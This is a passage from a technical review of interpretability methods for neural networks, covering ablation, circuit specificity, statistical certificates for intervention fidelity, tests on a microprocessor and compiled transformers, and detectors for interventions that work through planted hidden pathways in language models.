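Ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLP blocks hurt performance on that task barely more than ablating another task's circuit. The neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks, but they contained only a small fraction of the neurons that mattered on any one prompt. Mean ablation changed the sizes of the gaps but not the overall pattern, so the pattern is not explained by the arbitrary choice to set activations to zero.

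The larger circuits had passed the random-set control. Ablating them lowered accuracy more than ablating random sets of the same size, by an average of 56% of the model's intact accuracy under EAP-IG and 11% under RelP. This control alone would have shown that a circuit for addition was clearly better than chance, but not that ablating a circuit for science questions would have lowered addition accuracy about as much.

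Under EAP-IG, this result is almost unavoidable for the Gemma models because the components are so large. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and on a typical addition prompt the top 10% of components contained about 24 of them and almost no heads. Any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 share at least 22. The random control is also doubtful here. Li and Subramani describe it as having the same mix of heads and MLP blocks as the circuit but drawn from the components outside it, and the two or three MLP blocks left outside are too few for an exact match.

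This can't be the whole explanation, because the circuits in the Llama and Qwen models overlapped much less and were no more specific. Their gaps ranged from −0.6 to 2.7 points under EAP-IG and from −1.0 to 1.1 under RelP. The two Gemma models had gaps of about 13 points under RelP, so the RelP average of 5.4 comes almost entirely from them. Whether a Gemma circuit looks specific therefore depends on the method that selected it.

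The gap can also be small because accuracy has a floor. If ablating either of two circuits reduces accuracy to zero, the gap is zero however different the circuits are. Removing fewer components at a time, or using a graded metric, might reveal differences that these tests missed.

A few components looked specific to one task, addition. For each comparison with another task, the researchers took the components that EAP-IG selected on every addition prompt and excluded those that were also in the other task's circuit. Ablating the remaining components eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, ablating the equivalent components did about as much damage to other tasks as to their own, or more. Circuits for addition and science questions also overlap, so the shared components may be ones that the model needs for everything. Earlier researchers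 had interpreted overlapping circuits as a sign that two tasks share an algorithm.

The low reuse of neurons may reflect how the model works as well as noise in the selection. On indirect object prompts, ablating the neuron circuit did not change accuracy. Li and Subramani examined this more closely in Gemma 2 2B, using features from sparse autoencoders. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own top features lowered the correct name's log probability by 12 to 20, making it at least 160,000 times less probable. They infer that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. If so, a fixed list of features would poorly describe how the model does the task, even if every item on the list were correct.

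### Circuits selected to pass their own test

Control ablations are harder to interpret when a search has already used the ablation test to choose the circuit. For example, a model's score might be the sum of five contributions.

| Component | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 2 | 1 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 3 |

A search for the smallest circuit that keeps the score at 3 when everything else is set to zero would select C alone. When the model runs normally, however, D cancels C, and the score comes from A and B. Large networks have many more possible combinations, so a search that can ablate thousands of parts has a good chance of finding a small set that produces the right answer differently from the full network.

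A search can also succeed by luck. If 100 useless circuits each have a 5% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. To avoid this problem, the researcher can choose the circuit on one set of prompts and test it on another, as Li and Subramani did. A useless circuit then has only its original 5% chance of passing the second test. But held-out prompts would not expose the mistake about C, because D cancels C on those prompts too.

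An adversarial choice of ablations does expose the problem. The experimenter fixes the circuit, and an optimiser then chooses which other components to ablate so that the result is as bad as possible. If the circuit is C alone, the optimiser would ablate A and B and leave D running, which would bring the score to 0. A circuit of A and B would also fail, because the optimiser would ablate C and leave D running. Only a circuit that includes A, B, C and D keeps its score under every choice, and E makes no difference. To pass the test, a circuit must therefore include components that cancel each other, which makes it larger but closer to what happens in the normal run. Choosing the ablations at random is milder but would still reveal the problem, since the score of C would vary between 0 and 6.

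An adversary with too much freedom can make a good circuit fail. Suppose the original score is 3, and of 100 unimportant components, 50 add 0.05 each and 50 subtract 0.05 each. The adversary can lower the score to 0.5 by ablating only the 50 that add to it. If the signs vary at random from input to input, the experimenter can largely prevent this by making the adversary ablate the same components for a whole batch of inputs.

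### Statistical guarantees

Researchers often watch an experiment's results as it runs, stop when the evidence seems strong enough, or add more tests of the kind that failed. Ordinary confidence intervals can be misleading in these cases because they assume that the researcher fixed the number of tests in advance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides intervals that remain valid. To use them, the researcher must first state which inputs and interventions the claim covers, and must use a score between 0 and 1.

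For n tests fixed in advance, the average score lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true average with a probability of at least 1 − δ. With 2,000 tests and δ = 5%, this margin is 0.030. If the researcher wants to check after every test and stop at any point, the intervals must all be correct at once. One solution is to give the nth interval an error probability of 6δ/(π²n²), because these probabilities add up to δ over all n. The margin after 2,000 tests is then 0.070, so the freedom to stop at any time more than doubles it.

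A method based on betting gives much narrower intervals when the scores vary little. For each possible value m of the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the average is not m. Each test multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(Y − m), where Y is the score and λ is the bet, which can depend only on earlier results. If m is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The 95% interval contains every m against which the gambler has not yet reached $20. When Asiaee tested circuits for indirect objects in GPT-2 small, the method reduced the margin after 2,000 tests from 0.070 to about 0.005.

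The framework also lets researchers test the interventions most likely to fail more often, provided they correct for it afterwards. Suppose one such type makes up 2% of the interventions the claim covers. If a researcher draws 70% of the tests from the declared mixture and devotes the other 30% to this type, it will make up 31.4% of the tests. Each of its results then gets a weight of 0.02/0.314, or about 0.06, and every other result gets a weight of about 1.43. The weighted average still estimates the score for the declared mixture. This kind of sampling is better for finding failures than for confirming a high score. In one test on a simplified network, adaptive sampling needed 131 samples to confirm a score of at least 0.90, compared with 64 for ordinary sampling.

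When a researcher scans many candidates and reports the best, the simplest correction is to divide δ by the number of candidates. For the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, this widens the fixed margin after 2,000 tests from 0.030 to 0.047. The same correction addresses the problem of lucky circuits, but only if the researcher counts every candidate, including those an automated search discarded.

These guarantees apply only to the interventions that the researcher declared. Asiaee simplified a small network that reads handwritten digits and compared its answers with the original's while swapping some activations for those from another image. When each unit had a 10% chance of a swap, the two networks agreed 98.4% of the time, but at 50% they agreed only 55.9%. Neither figure is a general measure of how faithful the simplified network is.

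Asiaee acknowledges that the method makes an estimate reliable without showing that the researcher has measured the right thing. In GPT-2 small, restoring only the three name movers on corrupted prompts recovered an estimated 96.4% of the logit difference, and 110 tests were enough to certify a recovery of at least 90%. But a cross-section of a circuit can pass a restoration test, and this one omits the heads that determine which name the name movers copy. The certificate is valid for the score used, but that score counts any recovery above 100% as 100%, so it would not reveal a circuit that overshoots the full model.

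## Ablation tested on systems whose workings are known

Asiaee's certificates don't show whether an ablation score measures what it is meant to. Experiments on GPT-2 small can't show this either, because nobody has an independent account of how the model works. Researchers need to test ablation on a system they already understand.

### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried standard neuroscience methods, including lesions, on the MOS 6502, the chip that ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A nearly identical chip ran an early Atari games console. Another team had reconstructed the 6502's wiring from microscope photographs, so a simulation of its 3,510 transistors can run the original games. Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time and recorded whether the system still drew the first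 frame of each game they tested: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors | Share of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 45% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

Each of the 186 transistors in the second row is necessary for exactly one game. These transistors implement simple operations such as addition, which any program can use, so Jonas and Kording reject the idea of a "Donkey Kong transistor", even though a neuroscientist might describe similar neurons that way. The chip also dates from 1975, before any of the three games existed.

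A general-purpose transistor can look specific to one game if only that game needs it before the first frame. If Donkey Kong subtracts while it starts up and the other two games subtract only later, disabling a transistor in the subtraction circuit stops only Donkey Kong. A longer test would find the same transistor necessary for all three. A double dissociation can mislead in the same way, because one removal might stop only Donkey Kong and another only Space Invaders even though both games run on the same hardware and neither has its own mechanism.

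The ablations therefore correctly identified which parts were necessary, but it would be a mistake to name a part's function after the behaviour that happened to reveal it. Jonas and Kording think lesions would have been more informative if they could have controlled exactly which code the processor was running. On a chip that only added, the list of necessary transistors would at least include the adder and leave out circuits that addition doesn't need.

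"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" ablates each transistor with an unusual replacement value, forcing its input high so that it stays permanently on. A transistor that is on throughout startup anyway would seem dispensable under this test, even if the chip could not start with it off. Some of the 1,565 apparently dispensable transistors may be like this, and forcing transistors off would probably have produced a different list. The paper reports results only for forcing them on.

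*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a 2014 thought experiment, reaches a similar conclusion from cruder damage. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer and picks out the few that have only a video fault. All of these have damaged video cards, so she correctly concludes that the card is necessary for the display, but she still doesn't know how it produces a picture.

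Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, questions the use of a chip as a stand-in for a brain. Benster points out that a damaged computer tends to either crash or run, while damage to neurons is more likely to change behaviour subtly, so researchers may learn more from mapping a brain than from mapping a chip. Trained networks are closer to brains in this respect, since removing one attention head usually lowers a score only a little. Benster agrees that lesions across the whole chip would not reveal how it works, but argues that other interventions could. An experimenter could set the voltages on one transistor and measure its output, then do the same for a logic gate, and then for an adder. Together with the wiring diagram, these measurements could lead to a description that would satisfy an engineer. This method requires knowing where one module ends and the next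 begins, and Benster concedes that nobody knows this for the brain.

### A program compiled into a transformer

Tracr, a tool that Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, produces a system that is closer to a language model and just as well understood. It compiles a program into the weights of a tiny transformer. The program is written in RASP, a small language for operations that transformers can perform. No training takes place, so anyone can read the program to find out what each part of the transformer does.

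Miller and colleagues used Tracr to examine how the replacement value affects what counts as a correct circuit. One of their two networks outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are x's. On the input "a x b x" it should output 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The network has two layers with one attention head each, but the program uses neither the first head nor the second MLP block. The first MLP block marks each x with a 1 and every other character with a 0. The second layer's head then outputs the average of these marks over all positions up to and including the current one.

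The head needs two kinds of information to do this. It gets the marks from the MLP block and the positions directly from the input. It uses the positions to determine which characters come before the current one. The connection from the input to the head also carries the identity of each character, but the head does not use that information.

| Connection | What the network uses it for | Needed under zero ablation? | Needed under resample ablation? |
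|---|---|---|---|
| Input to MLP block | Which character is at each position | Yes | Yes |
| MLP block to head | Which characters are x's | Yes | Yes |
| Input to head | The number of each position | Yes | No |
| Head to output | The proportion | Yes | Yes |

Zero-ablating the connection from the input to the head deletes the position numbers. If the head then spread its attention evenly over the whole text, it would output 1/2 everywhere, which is wrong at two of the four positions. Resample ablation takes the connection's activations from another text, such as "x x a b". The characters differ but the position numbers are the same, so the head still receives everything it uses and the output doesn't change.

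Both results are correct. Zero ablation shows that the network needs position numbers to do its task, and resampling shows that whatever the network uses from the connection is the same in every text. Miller and colleagues conclude that the correct circuit is undefined until the researcher decides whether working out the positions is part of the task.

Whether a signal counts as constant also depends on where its replacement comes from. The position numbers are the same in every text but differ between positions within a text. Resampling from a different position, or using a mean pooled over all positions, would destroy them just as zeroing does. Two researchers who both report mean ablation could disagree about this connection if only one computed a separate mean for each position.

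Conmy and colleagues had already used this network and one that reverses a sequence to grade three automatic methods for finding circuits. ACDC works backwards from the output and ablates each connection in turn. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to ablate as much as possible while keeping the output close to the original. Head importance scoring estimates the effect of each ablation from gradients. All three methods used or approximated resample ablation, but they were graded against the connections that would be necessary under zero ablation.

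None of the methods fully recovered the circuit when measured against this key. They could hardly have done so, because under resampling the position connection has an effect of exactly zero, the same as a connection the program never uses, and no amount of data would raise its rank. All three methods scored perfectly on both networks when Miller and colleagues used the key for resample ablation instead and changed two of the methods to ablate connections rather than whole components. The original scores therefore depended on how well two ablation methods matched, as well as on the quality of the search.

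This is a problem for any benchmark that compares a search with a circuit someone found by hand. In a trained model, the hand-found circuit is the result of particular ablations, and a search that uses different ones may score lower even if its circuit is correct for the ablations it used.

### Activations that never occur in a normal run

The test on the compiled network settles a question about removing information. Other tests with known ground truth study interventions that substitute a meaningful value, usually the activation for a different answer, to see whether the output changes to that answer. Both kinds of intervention risk going off-distribution.

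Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that when some of a layer's activations are replaced and the others are kept, it is hard to avoid combinations that the network doesn't normally produce. In their simplest case, the joint activations of two neurons fill a circle of radius r around zero. One input gives (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is outside the circle because it is r√2 from the centre. The same can happen with any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the neurons' axes.

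Resample ablation of a single neuron performs this same operation, so the proof also covers ablation. It shows that some pairs of inputs produce an abnormal combination, but not that most do. If the activations fill the circle evenly, the combination from a randomly chosen pair falls outside it about 9% of the time. In a real layer, with thousands of neurons that depend on one another, the share could be very different.

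Grant and colleagues also found such shifts in real models with three common methods, none of which is strictly ablation. One adds the average difference between two groups of activations, and another replaces activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses gradient descent to find directions in activation space whose values can be swapped between inputs to change the answer in a predicted way. With each method, the altered activations as a group were further from normal activations than samples of normal activations were from each other.

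An unusual activation can be harmless. If a later component uses only the sum of two numbers, changing (2, 1) to (12, −9) does not affect it, because both pairs sum to 3. Grant and colleagues call such cases *harmless*. More formally, a change v is harmless to a weight matrix W if Wv = 0, because then W(h + v) = Wh for any activation h. Similarly, if the later computation depends only on whether a number is positive or negative, the number's size can change without affecting the result.

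They call a shift *pernicious* if it activates a pathway that normal inputs never activate. Such a pathway might produce the answer the experimenter predicted and so appear to confirm the hypothesis. It might also change the network's behaviour in ways the test doesn't measure. Their examples of both are synthetic, and they stress that whether a shift is harmful depends on the claim being tested. For example, if changes to several numbers cancel out in their sum, they matter to a claim about what each number contributes but not to one about the sum.

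The proposed remedy is an extra training objective for DAS that keeps altered activations close to normal ones. It reduced shifts away from normal activations in a language model with 7 billion parameters, without making the intervention less accurate. But it reduces harmless and harmful shifts alike, so it doesn't show which kind a given experiment had.

### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda constructed a case of the harmful kind in 2023. Grant and colleagues describe it as combining a direction that the later computation ignores with a *dormant* one. Activations don't vary between inputs along a dormant direction, but changing them along it can still affect the output.

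A network with three numbers is enough to show how this works. Let the input x be 1 or −1 equally often, let the hidden activations be (x, 0, x), and let

output = 2 × (second number) + (third number).

In every normal run, the third number alone determines the output. The first has no effect on it, and the second is always 0. Now take the direction that points equally along the first two numbers. On the input 1, the activations are (1, 0, 1), of which (½, ½, 0) lies along this direction. On the input −1, the corresponding part is (−½, −½, 0). Swapping the second part in for the first gives

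(1, 0, 1) − (½, ½, 0) + (−½, −½, 0) = (0, −1, 1),

and the output is 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1. This is exactly the answer for the other input. The experimenter would conclude that the direction carries the answer, although it consists of a number with no effect and a number that never changes.

Ablating the direction is equally misleading. The direction's average activation is 0, so zero and mean ablation both delete (½, ½, 0), which leaves (½, −½, 1) and an output of 0. The direction looks necessary because deleting it sets the dormant second number to −½, which cancels the real signal. Ablating the three numbers one at a time gives the right answer, since only the third has any effect. The mistake in this example comes from using a direction that mixes a varying number with a dormant one. This mistake is less likely when ablating whole neurons or heads than when ablating directions found by a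 search.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024, disputing how common such cases are in practice. The example shows only that the mistake is possible, so it can't settle this dispute. Finding out how often the mistake happens would require recognising it in trained models, where the true mechanism is unknown.

### Planting hidden pathways in real models

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made this testable by adding hidden pathways to four pretrained language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In one task, the model chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it chooses between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

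Each planted unit responds to one direction in the input to a later MLP block. Its output is

max(0, activation along the direction − threshold),

with the threshold slightly above the highest activation that any of the test prompts produces. If the highest is 4 and the threshold is 4.2, the unit outputs 0 on every prompt, but an intervention that pushes the activation to 5 makes it output 0.8. The output then favours one of the two answers. The models' choices on the test prompts therefore stay the same, and the researchers can switch the pathway off to find out whether an intervention relied on it. If the intervention produced the intended answer with the pathway on but not with it off, it succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

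They ran about 1.4 million interventions, each of which changed the residual stream at one position to make the model give the other answer. These included copying the whole activation from a matched prompt, adding the average difference between the two classes, and several forms of DAS. All of them substitute a value that stands for another answer rather than simply removing information, so the results concern ablation only indirectly.

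Liu and Chen first tested the obvious way to detect a harmful intervention, which is to measure how far the new activation is from normal ones. They then tested their own method. It reruns the model after the intervention, but holds each later MLP neuron within the range it normally has when the model gives the same answer. If the answer depends on neurons outside that range, the model's preference for it should shrink. The score is

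(logit difference − logit difference with neurons held in range) / typical logit difference,

where a positive logit difference favours the answer that the intervention produced, and a negative score counts as 0. If the intervention gives a difference of 3, holding the neurons in range changes it to −1, and the typical difference is 4, the score is (3 + 1)/4 = 1. A variant first moves each layer's activations towards combinations that occur in similar normal runs, then applies the ranges.

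The table compares the three methods on successful interventions only. Each number is the chance that the method gives a higher score to a wrong-mechanism success than to a genuine one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ranges cover the four models and two tasks.

| Planted pathway | Distance from nearest normal activation | Neurons held in range | Combinations corrected, then neurons held in range |
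|---|---|---|---|
| New units | 0.21–0.61 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Acts through one existing neuron | 0.25–0.60 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Acts through 64 existing neurons | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| Acts through 128 neurons, each within its normal range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from normal activations was a poor predictor of whether an intervention was sound, and on the pronoun task it did worse than guessing in every model. Interventions that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to normal activations than those that worked through the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen suggest that the planted pathways let a small change in activations alter the answer, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. This may partly reflect how strong they made the pathways, so interventions that work through natural hidden pathways may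 not stay as close to normal activations. The result still shows that an intervention can be close to normal activations without being sound.

Holding neurons in range did well on the first three kinds of pathway, but it was bound to, because the normal range of a newly planted unit is just 0. The method therefore switches the unit off, which is almost the same operation that the researchers used to define a wrong-mechanism success. The last row is a better test because each neuron looks normal and only the combination is abnormal. Correcting the combinations helped on both Pythia models, with scores of 0.73–0.85, but on the pronoun task it scored only 0.57 in GPT-2 small and 0.48 in Qwen. Liu and Chen describe this case as an open problem.

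#### Searches that find the hidden pathway

DAS was especially likely to use the planted pathways because it selects whatever changes the answer most easily. When the researchers trained it on models with one of the first three kinds of pathway, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on the planted units. On the choice between "is" and "are", the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 small, where the natural signal is strong, but 47–76% in Qwen. After the researchers excluded the directions that carry most of the genuine signal, DAS still changed the answer in 8–26% of cases on the pronoun task, depending on the model and the kind of pathway. Most of those successes came from the planted units.

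In GPT-2 small, adding a penalty for unusual activations in later layers largely fixed the unrestricted search. The share of successes on the pronoun task that depended on the planted pathways fell from 98.5–100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty didn't fix the search that excluded the genuine directions, where more than 90% of the remaining successes still came through the planted units.

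The same design could show whether optimal ablation lowers the loss by activating a backup, although Liu and Chen did not test this. A researcher would plant a pathway that compensates for a removed component, fit the constant that replaces the component's output, and then switch the pathway off to see whether the loss rises again.

#### Models without planted pathways

The researchers also applied their detector to the original models, and these results are more relevant to the disagreement between Makelov and Wu. They counted a successful intervention as suspicious if holding neurons in range removed more than one typical logit difference. For the standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in any model or task.

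The search with excluded directions was more informative. In Pythia-6.9B, DAS could still change the answer in 24–33% of cases on average when the search excluded only the direction it had already found and the strongest component of the activations' variation. None of the 2,232 successes showed signs of coming from a hidden pathway. A simpler explanation is that the genuine signal extends over many directions, and Liu and Chen cite Wu and colleagues for this reading.

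Qwen was the exception. With the same exclusion, 49 of 154 successes on "is" or "are" and 10 of 71 on pronouns were suspicious, all of them at the last word of the prompt. These cases involved existing neurons pushed beyond their usual range, not silent ones. The researchers call them candidates because, without a planted pathway to switch off, they can't confirm that the mechanism was wrong.

On balance, this supports Wu and colleagues for common interventions on simple tasks, but only for pathways that push individual neurons out of their normal range. In the models with planted pathways, the same cutoff detected 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes when individual neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% when only their combination was abnormal. A model could therefore contain many pathways of the second kind and still pass the test.

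The detector also misses pathways that run through attention or earlier words, because it checks only MLP neurons at the last position. Later layers may compensate when neurons are held in range, which would distort the score for the same reason that self-repair distorts ablation. The scores are also somewhat unstable, since rerunning one GPT-2 experiment on different hardware changed several of them by up to 0.21.

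### From built systems to trained ones

Ablation failures on a known system carry over to other networks more readily than successes do. Resampling misses the position connection because the signal is the same in every text, and the same will happen in a network of any size that relies on such a signal. The dormant direction misleads for an algebraic reason that doesn't depend on the system having only three numbers. These examples don't show how often such problems occur in trained models.

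A perfect score on a compiled network is much weaker evidence. Apart from its idle parts, the network that counts x's has only six possible connections between its input, MLP block, head and output, whereas the searches on GPT-2 small had to choose among more than 32,000. The compiled program also has no backup that takes over when the head fails. A search method could therefore get every connection right here and still miss most of a circuit that repairs itself. Planting a pathway in a trained model keeps the model's natural complications, but a person still designed the pathway, and the detectors do best on designs that match their assumptions.

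In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) argues for testing neuroscience methods on trained networks instead of microprocessors. Trained networks share basic properties with brains, such as units that add up weighted inputs and work in parallel, and experimenters can observe and change every part of them. Lindsay also considers it an advantage that nobody knows beforehand how these networks work. Someone who knows the answer may steer the analysis towards it without noticing, and testing on tidy systems favours methods that find the simple mechanisms people already expect. Without a known answer, researchers can use a method to form a hypothesis about a trained network, then check it with new experiments.

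Zeroing the same heads on new prompts would repeat any mistake that zeroing causes, so the new experiments have to be of a different kind. Comparing ablation's results with a mechanism that is already known would expose the mistake. For example, one researcher could plant a mechanism in a trained model, and another could look for it by ablation without being told where it is.
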